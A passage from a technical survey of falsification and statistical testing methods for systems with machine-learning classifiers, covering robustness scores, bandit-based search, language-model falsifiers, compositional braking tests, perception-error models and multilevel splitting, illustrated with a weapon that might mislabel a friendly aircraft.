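Suppose a weapon has four modes: searching, tracking, missile label and launch. It goes from tracking to missile label when the flight margin reaches zero, and from there to launch when the label has lasted 20 seconds. At its closest, the returning aircraft in the Patriot example was two transitions from a launch and 0.5 units from the next guard. An aircraft that has had the label for 12 seconds is one transition from a launch and 8 seconds from the next guard. The tester combines the two measures into a single score by dividing each guard distance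 by a maximum, say 10 units for the flight margin and 20 seconds for the label, and adding the result to the number of transitions left. The scores are 2 + 0.05 = 2.05 and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so a search would continue from the aircraft that already has the wrong label.

This approach requires the system's mode diagram, which an outside tester rarely has. The real system may never take the shortest route on the diagram. A yes-or-no guard, such as the missing IFF reply, still has no distance to measure. If a neural network assigns the label, the whole network is a single transition whose guard is the classifier's margin. Mode distance then places that margin within a longer chain of events, but the tester must still obtain the margin separately.

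### Valued Booleans

*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, by Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology (2019), changes how the parts of a requirement combine. It gives each statement two values, a truth value and a non-negative number for how strongly the statement is true or false. For a threshold, the number is the usual margin, so a speed of 110 under a limit of 120 gives (true, 10). For an equality, such as "label = missile", the number is an arbitrary constant K, whether the statement is true or false. A label comparison on its own therefore still doesn't show how close the label is to changing.

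For each "and" or "or" in the formula, the tester chooses between the ordinary rule and an additive one. They treat "A or B" as follows, where x and y are the strengths of A and B:

| Case | Ordinary rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | true, the larger of x and y | true, x + y |
| Only A true | true, x | true, x |
| Both false | false, the smaller of x and y | false, 1/(1/x + 1/y) |

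Consider a friendly aircraft and the requirement "outside the engagement zone or not labelled a missile". With distances in metres and K set to 500, the two rules score some invented situations like this:

| Position | Label | Ordinary rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m outside | friendly | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| 3,000 m outside | missile | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 200 m outside | friendly | 500 | 700 |
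| 200 m outside | missile | 200 | 200 |
| 100 m inside | friendly | 500 | 500 |

At 3,000 metres, a wrong label lowers the additive score by 500 but makes no difference under the ordinary rule. A search that uses the additive score and finds a wrong label by chance at long range will therefore keep those conditions and bring the aircraft closer. This is an advantage over the ordinary rule, under which the search would discard the discovery. But the additive score does not help find the first wrong label, because it depends only on range as long as the label is correct, and inside the zone every correctly labelled run scores 500.

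The additive rule also changes "always". It combines the values at successive moments by the formula for electrical resistors in parallel, apart from a correction for the length of the time step. A run with values of 1 and 3 scores 1/(1/1 + 1/3) = 0.75, while one with 1 and 1 scores 0.5. The ordinary rule takes the minimum, so both runs score 1 and the second near miss has no effect. But the additive rule can give a higher score to a run that came closer to failing. A run with values of 0.9, 100 and 100 scores 0.88, while one with 1, 3 and 3 scores 0.6. Eddeland and colleagues found that the better choice depends on both the system and the requirement. The additive rule looks more promising where a wrong label has to persist before the weapon fires, because several near misses in a row then matter more than an isolated one.

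### Putting quantities back into the specification

Sometimes a requirement is flat only because its writer discarded a number. Volvo's engineers write requirements as block diagrams in Simulink, a modelling program, and the last block outputs 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it does not. Eddeland and colleagues built a tool that translates such diagrams into signal temporal logic. One diagram requires engine speed and road speed to stay below set limits. Its translation can be "engine speed below its limit and road speed below its limit", which has many possible robustness values, or "the final signal is not 0", which has two. Both formulas are true in the same runs, but only the first can guide a search.

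Diagrams usually express behaviour over time with feedback loops, which are hard to translate. An "always" over ten seconds in steps of a hundredth of a second has 1,001 "and"s and more than 31,000 characters when written out in full. The tool therefore uses a template if someone has supplied one and otherwise treats the loop as a black box, keeping only its output. If that output is 0 or 1, the translation is correct but loses the margin.

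A tester can recover such margins by replacing each yes-or-no signal with the quantities that produced it. The tester first replaces "engaged" with the class label and the rules of engagement, then replaces the label with flight thresholds or class probabilities. The new formula has the same failures as the old one only if the weapon actually uses those quantities. If the tester has guessed them, the formula is a surrogate, and the tester needs to check every failure found with it against the original requirement.

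Two logically equivalent formulas can guide a search differently. One of Volvo's example diagrams limits a car to 50 km/h in third gear or lower and to 200 km/h otherwise. This can be written as "(low gear and below 50) or (not low gear and below 200)", or as "(if low gear, then below 50) and (if not low gear, then below 200)". In second gear at 40 km/h, "low gear" has the value 3 − 2 = 1, and the speed margins are 10 and 160. The "or" version gives the larger of min(1, 10) and min(−1, 160), which is 1. The "if" version gives the smaller of max(−1, 10) and max(1, 160), which is 10. At 45 km/h, the "or" version still gives 1, while the "if" version drops to 5. A rule whose limits depend on an object's class has the same structure, so the "if" version would usually preserve more of the margin.

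### Metres against probabilities

Once the label is a probability, the requirement mixes units. Suppose the requirement for a friendly aircraft is "always (outside the zone or P_missile below 0.5)". The robustness at each moment is the larger of the distance outside the zone, in metres, and the shortfall, which is the amount by which P_missile is below 0.5. For an aircraft 3,000 metres outside the zone, the robustness is 3,000 whether the shortfall is 0.4 or 0.05, even though at 0.05 the aircraft is very nearly classified as a missile. At 500 metres inside the zone with a shortfall of 0.4, the robustness is the larger of −500 and 0.4, so it depends only on the probability.

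A search would therefore bring the aircraft into the zone first, regardless of how the classifier labelled it, and then try to confuse the classifier from there. If the search had already discarded the approach paths that cause confusion, the score would not guide it back to them. The additive rule includes both quantities, but when the classifier's term falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the sum only falls from 3,000.4 to 3,000.05, a smaller change than flying one metre closer would produce. In kilometres, the two terms would start at 3 and 0.4, so the course of the search depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

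Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem, and their solution is never to combine the two numbers. They borrow from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which to play next. Here each part of the requirement is a machine, and each round goes as follows:

1. The bandit algorithm picks a part to work on, either range or class.
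2. An ordinary optimiser proposes a disturbance, using only the earlier runs in which it worked on that part.
3. After the simulation, the monitor scores that part, but only over the moments when the other part is already violated.
4. The part's reward becomes the fraction by which its score has fallen, (highest score − latest score) / highest score.

If the range score has fallen from 3,000 to 1,500 and the class score from 0.4 to 0.3, their rewards are 0.5 and 0.25. Measuring range in kilometres would give the same reward, because the units cancel. The algorithm mostly picks the part with the higher reward but sometimes tries the other. One version, ε-greedy, tries the other at random in a small share of rounds, and another, UCB1, adds a bonus for parts it has tried less often. Each part is scored only at moments when the other is violated, so a negative score always means that the whole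 requirement has failed.

The authors compared this with Breach, an established falsification tool, on models of a car transmission, a fuel controller and a magnetic levitation system. To provoke the scale problem, they multiplied one output by various factors and adjusted the requirement to match, so the task itself stayed the same. These are average numbers of successes in 30 trials:

| Requirement | Output multiplied by | Breach | Bandit (UCB1) |
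|---|---|---|---|
| In third gear, speed stays above a limit | 1 | 20.2 | 29.2 |
| | 1,000 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Speed and engine speed both stay below limits | 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| | 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |
| In normal mode, the fuel mixture stays near its target | 1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| | 1,000 | 4.8 | 15.0 |

Rescaling made Breach almost useless on the requirement with two speed limits and hardly affected the bandit. Rescaling can also favour Breach. With road speed divided by 100, Breach succeeded in 29.6 trials on that requirement, about the same as the bandit. On the unscaled benchmarks, UCB1 had a higher average than Breach for all eleven types of requirement, while ε-greedy did worse than Breach on two.

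These results apply only partly to a wrong-class engagement. Zhang and colleagues assume that each part of the requirement is fairly easy to violate by itself. Third gear is a yes-or-no condition like a label, but almost any drive reaches it. In the weapon example, flying into the zone is easy, so the class part can be scored over the moments spent there. The range part can be scored only over moments when the classifier already favours "missile", and most runs have none. The bandit method handles unequal units but cannot make up for a missing margin. If the tester has only the label, the class score is +1 in every correct run and its reward is (1 − 1)/1 = 0.

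### Language models as falsifiers

An engineer given the car example would know to press the accelerator without seeing a robustness value. In a September 2026 study, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested whether a language model can use such knowledge. Their program asks the model for one set of inputs at a time, runs a simulation with them, and adds the result to the next prompt.

All four versions of the prompt gave the model robustness values rather than verdicts alone. The simplest version listed numbered inputs and the robustness of up to ten recent runs. The second added the formula and the names of the signals, the third added output values over time, and the fourth added the moment that determined the robustness. On the 120 speed limit, a small model, GPT-5-nano, needed 25.2 simulations on average with the simplest prompt and failed in one of ten attempts. With the formula and signal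 names such as "throttle" and "brake", it needed 1.4 simulations on average and succeeded every time.

For the main comparison the authors used a larger model, GPT-5-mini, with the fullest prompt on 21 requirements from a 2025 competition between falsification tools. It ranked first on 14 of them, including two ties, although they allowed it only 100 simulations per attempt, against 1,500 for the other tools. The best competitor was usually FReaK, which fits a simplified model to the system's behaviour and searches that model for the next input. The table gives successes in ten attempts, with the average number of simulations per success in brackets:

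| Requirement | Best competition tool | Language model | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (AT1) | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Gear changes (AT53) | 10 (1.1) | 10 (2.3) | 10 (18.6) |
| Gear changes (AT51) | 10 (8.7) | 0 | 1 (923) |
| Gear changes (AT54) | 10 (2.4) | 0 | 3 (932) |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) | 10 (38.6) |

On six requirements, including the speed limit, the language model found a failure with its first simulation in every attempt. It chose that simulation from the formula and the signal names, before seeing any results, so a version given only verdicts would presumably have done as well. However, the transmission benchmark has been public since 2015 and may have been in the model's training data.

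The gear requirements are closer to the class-label problem. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the inputs change. On AT51 and AT54, the language model never found a failure, but FReaK always did. The paper suggests telling the model how engine speed determines the gear. In the weapon example, that would mean telling it how radar measurements determine the label.

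This method might work well for a classifier with written rules. If the criteria for a missile include "no IFF reply", a language model could disable Mode 4 and Mode 1 together, a step that the robustness does not guide the search toward. But a neural classifier has no written criteria, and there may be no name for the combination of noise and geometry that makes it misclassify. The method is also slow. GPT-5-mini took about 82 seconds per iteration on the transmission benchmark, so the method makes sense mainly where each simulation takes a long time.

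## An emergency-braking system with an image classifier: finding which errors matter

Many of a classifier's errors have no consequences. An emergency-braking system that fails to recognise a car 200 metres away has time to recognise it later, and one that fails at walking pace can still stop. A search that looked only for wrong labels would report these errors alongside the few that cause a crash. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) avoids this by splitting the search in two. One part looks for the driving conditions in which a wrong label could cause a crash, and the other looks for wrong labels in those conditions.

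### Two idealised classifiers

The main test system is a simulated car approaching a stationary vehicle. A radar measures the distance within 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relies on a camera and a neural network that detects whether a vehicle is ahead. The distance must always stay above zero. A run depends on the starting speed (up to 40 miles per hour), the starting distance (up to 60 metres) and the camera picture. Speed and distance are easy to search, but a picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million colour values, far too many for a falsification tool to vary.

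The method therefore leaves the real network out of the first stage:

1. The falsification tool, Breach, simulates the car with an idealised classifier that is always right and maps the speeds and distances that lead to a collision.
2. It repeats this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. The two maps together give the region of uncertainty, the conditions in which the car stops safely with the first classifier but crashes with the second.
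4. A separate program, the machine-learning analyser, looks for pictures from that region that the real network gets wrong. It runs only the network, not the car.
5. Breach runs the full simulation with the real network and those pictures. A crash is a failure of the whole system. If there is none, the tester updates the region and returns to step 4.

Outside the region, the label doesn't affect whether the car crashes. A slow car stops in time anyway, and a fast car that starts too close crashes even if it recognises the obstacle.

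The two extremes identify the whole region only if more errors always make the outcome worse. That is plausible for braking, where each missed detection delays the brakes, but less certain for software that tracks objects over time. In the Tempe crash, the pedestrian's class kept changing. A classifier that gave her the same wrong class throughout might have done less harm, in which case the always-wrong simulation would not have revealed the danger.

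### Reducing pictures to three numbers

The analyser searches only pictures made by placing a car in a photograph of a desert road and varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. Each of these three values is a number between 0 and 1, so every picture is a point in a cube.

The distance axis connects the two searches. A starting distance of 40 metres is 0.2 on this axis and 56 metres is 0.28, so the full axis covers 200 metres. Since the label matters only between 30 and 60 metres, the analyser has to search only the slice from 0.15 to 0.30, or 15% of the cube. This correspondence was set up by hand, but a simulator that renders its own pictures could supply it automatically.

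They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two networks trained on a large public collection of photographs, with 1,000 pictures each. They used a lattice sequence because it spreads points more evenly than random sampling, which tends to leave gaps and clusters. The first coordinate of point number i is i/1000, and each of the other two is the fractional part of i times a different irrational number. With √2, for example, the second coordinates begin 0.414, 0.828, 0.243.

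The analyser uses the 1,000 labels to interpolate a map of where the network fails. The map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results on 8.7% of 300 random test pictures, and from Inception-v3's on 17.3%. The map is accurate enough to guide the search, but the tester still has to run the network on each suspect picture. AlexNet often missed cars in the middle of the road and recognised those in either lane, perhaps because its training pictures included few cars in the middle. Inception-v3 made fewer errors, but one was isolated among correct results, where a coarser sample could easily have missed it.

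### Which errors caused a collision

Dreossi and colleagues then returned AlexNet's errors to the full simulation:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | safe |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | safe |

An error inside the region may or may not cause a collision, because the always-wrong classifier stays wrong for the whole run, while a real classifier may recognise the car later.

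The isolated Inception-v3 error was harmless. The car in that picture was 4.88 metres away, well within radar range, so the braking system ignored the network's label. From that distance, the car with the braking system crashed at any speed above about 4 miles per hour, whether the label was right or wrong.

A second experiment used a different simulator and a small network that the authors had trained to recognise cows on the road. The network classified 95% of its validation pictures correctly. The authors skipped the idealised classifiers and varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. This car had no radar, so only the network's label could trigger the brakes. Most of the misclassified pictures they tried led to a collision, though the paper gives no count.

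### From braking to engagement

The same division of work suits the search for wrong-class engagements. A perfect classifier never causes such an engagement, while a classifier that is always wrong causes one whenever the other conditions for firing are met. Those conditions can often be measured on a continuous scale, so an ordinary falsifier can find where they are met.

Suppose a weapon may fire at missiles within 20 kilometres, and the label has to last 20 seconds before it can fire. A friendly aircraft flies past in a straight line at 220 metres per second. It covers 4.4 kilometres in 20 seconds, so to stay in the zone that long it must pass within √(20² − 2.2²), or about 19.9 kilometres, of the weapon. If the tester is considering passes up to 40 kilometres away, about half can be ruled out. The falsifier can find this boundary by tracking the time spent in the zone, which changes smoothly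 with the passing distance.

Inside the boundary, though, the label alone determines whether the weapon launches, as in the earlier examples with an engagement zone. In the first braking example, the radar and the car's ability to stop kept the region where a wrong label matters small. This weapon has no equivalent, so it resembles the car that had to recognise cows. A separate safeguard would shrink the region. For example, if a transponder reply blocked a launch regardless of the label, only flights with a silent transponder would remain in it.

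Even in the braking example, the distance doesn't guide the search towards a wrong label. At 27 miles per hour and 45 metres, the robustness was −23.86 with the obstacle in the middle of the road and +9.09 with it moved to the right. Whether the simulated car brakes in time changes when the label flips, so if a falsifier moved the obstacle gradually towards the middle, the distance wouldn't show that the network was about to fail.

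Dreossi and colleagues found errors by sampling, which worked because their networks failed often. In the first section's example, where one run in 32,000 gives a wrong label, 1,000 random pictures would have a 3% chance of including an error. Separating the searches still makes sampling much faster, because the analyser doesn't simulate the vehicle. At 10 milliseconds per picture, the 3.2 million samples needed to estimate that rate with a 10% relative error would take about nine hours instead of six years. Dreossi and colleagues suggest future work on measuring which changes to a picture reduce the network's confidence, which would give the second search a graded quantity to follow.

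### From a confusion matrix to a system-level probability

Developers usually summarise a classifier's errors in a confusion matrix, which shows how often it gives each label to objects of each true class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, used such a matrix to calculate how likely a system is to meet a requirement. Their example is a car that must stop just before a stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is standing there, and must not stop otherwise. The numbers in their matrix are illustrative:

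| Label given | Pedestrian | Other object | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing there | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The columns are the true classes. At each step the car receives a new label and acts on it. "Pedestrian" makes it prepare to stop, "other object" makes it slow to a crawl, and "nothing there" makes it speed up. Since each label leads to a known speed and position, the matrix gives the probability of each possible next state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Standard software can then calculate the probability that the car meets the requirement without simulating individual runs.

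At its highest starting speed, the car has to slow down at every step to stop in time for a pedestrian. The classifier must label the pedestrian as either "pedestrian" or "other object" nine times in a row, with probability 12/15 each time, and then as "pedestrian", with probability 10/15. The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089, so a classifier that recognises pedestrians two-thirds of the time stops the car in about one run in eleven. The paper gives 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

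Badithela and colleagues also found that no single setting of the classifier is best for every requirement. Labelling more objects as pedestrians makes the car stop more reliably for real ones, but it also makes the car stop more often when the pavement is empty. For a weapon, recognising every missile conflicts in a similar way with never mislabelling a friendly aircraft.

If the weapon fires on a single wrong label, the probability of a wrong-class engagement is the matrix entry for friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. When such engagements are rare, that entry is hard to estimate. In the running example, measuring it to within 10% still takes 3.2 million samples. The entry is also an average over the whole test set, so it gives the same error rate for a distant aircraft in clutter as for a nearby one in clear air.

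### Sampling errors instead of pictures

A perception-error model takes a short description of the scene and returns the probability that the real detector will detect correctly what is there, so the error rate can vary with the scene. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) used one because driving-simulator images look too different from real ones to test a detector trained on real traffic. They ran such a detector on the KITTI street images and recorded which of 37,498 vehicles and other obstacles it found. They then trained a small network to predict the result from each obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion.

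In the simulator, this model replaces the camera. One car follows another 15 metres behind at 70 kilometres per hour, until the car in front brakes. At each of 100 time steps, the program draws "detected" or "missed" with the probability given by the model. A crash requires a long series of misses, and the probability of a simulated run is the product of the probabilities of its draws. The search can therefore treat a missed detection as a disturbance of known probability, without having to find the picture that causes it.

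The authors estimated the crash probability by importance sampling. Their proposal distribution changes the detection rate according to the distance between the cars. Over ten rounds of 100 runs, the cross-entropy method moved it towards the runs with the lowest robustness. It learned to leave detection almost unchanged at safe distances and to add misses only when the cars were close. These are averages over ten repetitions:

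| How the program draws detections | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| At the model's own rates | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| By a coin toss at every step | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| By a coin toss, with more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| By the learned proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The coin toss causes the most crashes, but its estimates are useless. It adds misses even at distances where they have no effect, so nearly all its runs are extremely improbable in real traffic and receive almost no weight. Its estimate rose 18,000-fold when the number of runs increased tenfold. The learned proposal does far better, but its standard error is still three-quarters of the estimate. Checking the result by random testing is impractical because it would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs.

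The model also has to be accurate for very small probabilities. Even if the detector had found all 37,498 obstacles, its true miss rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 12,500, at 95% confidence. Any lower rate that the model predicts for a particular scene is an extrapolation.

This model covers only missed obstacles, not false alarms where nothing is there. A mislabeled friendly aircraft is a real object, so a tester could train a similar model to predict the label instead of whether the object is detected. If the weapon fires only after 20 seconds of "missile" labels, the tester can use the length of the longest unbroken series as a score, as with the label's duration in the mode-distance example. This score isn't available if a single label is enough to fire.

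### Errors that last

Both probabilistic methods draw a new result at each step. In Badithela and colleagues' chain, the probability of an error depends only on the true class. In Innes and Ramamoorthy's model, it depends on the described scene, so an obstacle that stays hidden remains hard to detect, but a condition missing from the description, such as fog, has no lasting effect. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their description omits weather and time of day.

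In the pedestrian example, assuming that errors are independent makes the car look worse than it might be. If the classifier kept its first label for the whole run, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 0.67, instead of 0.089. For a weapon that waits for a lasting label, the same assumption can make the weapon look safer than it is. Suppose its classifier checks a friendly aircraft once per second and wrongly reports a missile in 1% of checks, and the weapon engages only after 20 such reports in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of this happening over a given 20 seconds is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

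Now suppose one flight in a hundred passes through heavy radar clutter. The classifier is wrong 90% of the time on those flights and 0.1% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but the probability of 20 wrong labels in a row is about 0.01 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.0012, which is about one flight in 800. The confusion matrix would be the same in both cases.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, addressed this by keeping lighting conditions separate. They studied an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright pictures but only 54% of dark ones. With a separate matrix for each condition, they calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline over 40 steps, for an aircraft that most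 likely starts on the line and pointing along it:

| Lighting | Probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Redrawn at every step | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single matrix for all the images, which amounts to changing the light at random from one step to the next. The resulting figure, 0.307, is ten times the figure for a bright day and little more than half the figure for a dark one. Watson and colleagues' method accounts only for the conditions that the tester thinks to separate, and it still treats errors within each condition as independent.

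*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty in the error rates themselves. If a detector finds the obstacle in 9 of 10 pictures, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 0.55 to over 0.99. The paper calculates such a range for each band of distances, widens it to allow for changes within the band, and then works out the lowest and highest probability that a braking car would stop safely. The car crashed in 330 of 500 simulated test runs, often enough for random testing to check the answer. The calculated range contained the true value for every band width tested, whereas a model that treated the measured rates as exact never did.

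In Cleaveland and colleagues' model, too, detection depends only on the current state. Their 181,000 pictures came from 500 runs, about 360 per run, and successive pictures in a run look much alike. The formula for the ranges treats the pictures as independent, so the ranges may be too narrow.

Testers can also insert errors directly. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a tool that adds six types of false perception between a simulated car's perception and control software. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds that the effect of a perception failure on accident risk depends on whether and how the car is braking, which fits the idea of a region where errors matter. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats perception as the true environment plus an error, which may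 be random noise, a lasting bias or a sudden jump. Clutter affects a classifier more like a lasting bias than like random noise drawn afresh at every step.

A run-time safeguard could shrink the region where errors matter. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that corrects a car's perception as it drives. In one example run, the corrected car steered mostly like one with perfect perception, but it overreacted on a slight bend.

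These error rates come from particular test conditions and may not hold elsewhere. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for this. They calculate a safety probability from ranges of error rates, then use data from the new environment to estimate how likely its rates are to fall within those ranges. The result might be 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. For a weapon sent to a new region, the check would require recordings from that region in which someone has established what each object was.

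## Classifier margins as intermediate levels toward a rare misclassification

Random sampling alone will rarely find an error in a mature weapon's classifier, but the logit margin shows which samples came closest to being misclassified. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses a margin of this kind to estimate how often a neural network goes wrong when its input varies at random.

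Their method is an adaptive form of multilevel splitting, which estimates a rare event's probability as a product of larger probabilities. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), the technique goes back to the 1950s, when researchers used it to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules.

### Reaching a rare error in common steps

Let s be the margin, with s ≥ 0 meaning a wrong label, and let L₁ < L₂ < … < L₄ be levels below zero. Then

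P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L₄)

If the levels are close enough together, a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw a population of disturbances from the nominal distribution and compute the margin of each.
2. Set the level so that the tenth of the population with the highest margins reaches it. If that level would be above zero, use zero.
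3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction that reached the level.
4. If the level is zero, stop. Otherwise discard the samples below it and copy the survivors at random until the population is back to full size.
5. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. Then return to step 2.

In the first section's example, where the margin is x − 4, a typical run goes like this:

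| Level | Disturbance x | Margin | Fraction reaching it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | −2.72 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | −1.67 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.09 | −0.91 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.72 | −0.28 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.000032 |

The last line is the correct answer, 3.2 in 100,000, although no single step depended on an event rarer than one in ten.

The moves in step 5 follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the copies in the proportions of the nominal distribution. For example, if a copy is at x = 1.5 after the first level, the algorithm rejects a step to 1.1 because it falls below the level, and the copy stays where it is. The algorithm always accepts a step to 1.35, which is a more probable value. It accepts a step to 1.9 with probability 0.51, because the nominal density there is 0.51 times that at 1.5. If it accepted every step to a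 less probable value, the population would drift towards extreme disturbances and the later fractions would be too large. Because it accepts only some of them, the samples that pass the final level are draws from the failure distribution.

If the objective were only the label, scored −1 for a correct run and +1 for a wrong one, the first level would be −1. Every sample would reach it, so the running estimate would stay at 1 in every round.

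### What splitting costs

Each factor adds (1 − P)/(NP) to the square of the relative error, where P is now that factor and N is the population size. In the example, the four factors of 0.1 add 9/N each and the last adds about 2/N. A relative error of 10% therefore requires a population of about 3,800, if the moves are long enough to make the copies independent of one another.

However, each move requires another run. With ten moves per copy, splitting takes about 156,000 runs, or 109 days at one minute per run, compared with six years for random testing. With 1,000 moves per copy, a setting Webb and colleagues often used, splitting takes 15 million runs, or 29 years. The advantage of splitting is clearer for rarer errors. At a failure rate of one in a billion, random testing needs 100 billion runs, while splitting with 1,000 moves per copy needs about 65 million.

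The shifted importance sampling in the first section needed only 450 runs, but the tester had to know where the failures were. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* warns that importance sampling can do worse than random testing when the rare event has two or more most likely forms. Suppose the classifier also outputs "missile" when x is below −4. The failure probability doubles, but a proposal centred on 4 produces a value below −4 about once in 10¹⁵ runs, so the estimate will almost certainly miss half the failures. Splitting with the margin |x| − 4 would keep about half its population on each side. Splitting can still lose a region where the margin stays low until just before the failure, because the early levels discard those samples.

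### Tests against random sampling and proof

Webb and colleagues first tested their method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network comes with 500 properties, each a condition on its output over some range of inputs. It is small enough for formal verification to prove whether any input in the range violates the property. Such an input exists for 172 of the properties but not for the other 328.

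Splitting found a violation of each of the 172 properties and none of the others, with inputs drawn uniformly from each range, a population of 10,000 and 1,000 moves per copy. Ten billion random samples missed the violations of eight properties. A typical estimate took about 3 seconds by splitting and 3 minutes by random sampling. The two methods agreed closely for probabilities above about 3 in 10 million, where random sampling was accurate. The experiment confirms that the rarest violations exist but does not independently verify how rare they are.

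The other tests used image classifiers. The disturbance changed every pixel of an image by a random amount drawn uniformly within a limit. The score was the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the original class.

| Pictures | Network | Population | Random samples | Time per estimate, splitting | Time per estimate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Two hidden layers of 256 units | 10,000 | 5 billion | A few minutes | About 20 minutes |
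| Small colour photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | About 2 million parameters | 300 | 5 million | 5 to 15 minutes | About an hour |

The estimates again agreed with random sampling wherever errors were common enough for it to find them. The photographs needed more moves per copy than the digits, which have about a quarter as many inputs.

If no wrong label exists, the levels rise slowly but never reach zero, so the algorithm needs a probability floor at which to stop. In their last experiment, Webb and colleagues set this floor at e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) and compared splitting with a method that proves that no change within a limit can alter the label. They used 50 digits and a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The proof method may fail to certify digits that are safe, so the share it certifies is a lower bound on the safe share. Splitting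 gives an upper bound, because wrong labels may exist with a probability below the floor. For changes of 0.2 and 0.3, the proof method ran out of memory, but splitting still worked. The splitting results showed that resistance to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

A figure like 10⁻¹⁰⁹ is the share of all possible pixel changes that alter the label, not a failure rate in service. Independent changes to every pixel look like fine static rather than fog, clutter or an unusual angle. A weapon tester would have to replace the uniform distribution with a nominal distribution of real conditions, which the algorithm would accept without modification. The tester would also need a different score, because Webb and colleagues counted any change of label, while the weapon example concerns only changes to "missile". For the friendly aircraft with logits of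 5.6 for the correct class, 3.0 for "hostile aircraft" and 2.1 for "missile", their score is −2.6, but the margin for "missile" is −3.5.

Each of these estimates also concerns disturbances around a single picture. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, average over all the pictures a classifier might see and compare each label with the true class, not with the original label. They found that a few fragile pictures usually dominate this average, so one random disturbance per picture was often accurate enough without splitting. This would help a weapon tester only if the overall error rate were high. At one error in 32,000, the tester would still need millions of samples, however the errors are distributed among the approaches.

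### Confidence and the logit margin

A tester might score runs by confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, because many systems report it and it is easy to interpret. Its weakness is rounding. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. With two classes, the correct class rounds to a probability of exactly 1 once the wrong class trails by about 17 logits:

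| "Missile" trails by (logits) | True probability of "missile" | Stored probability of "friendly aircraft" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.993307 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.999955 |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9999997 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 40 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |

The last two runs are tied, so a search that starts among runs like these has no difference in score to guide it, just as if it had only the class label. The missile's probability minus the highest other probability has the same problem, because both runs score −1. But single precision can store very small numbers, so the missile's probability itself is not rounded to zero. A tester who receives the full class probabilities can recover the logit margin by subtracting the logarithm of the aircraft's probability from the logarithm of the missile's. The margin can't be recovered from a display that shows only "100%".

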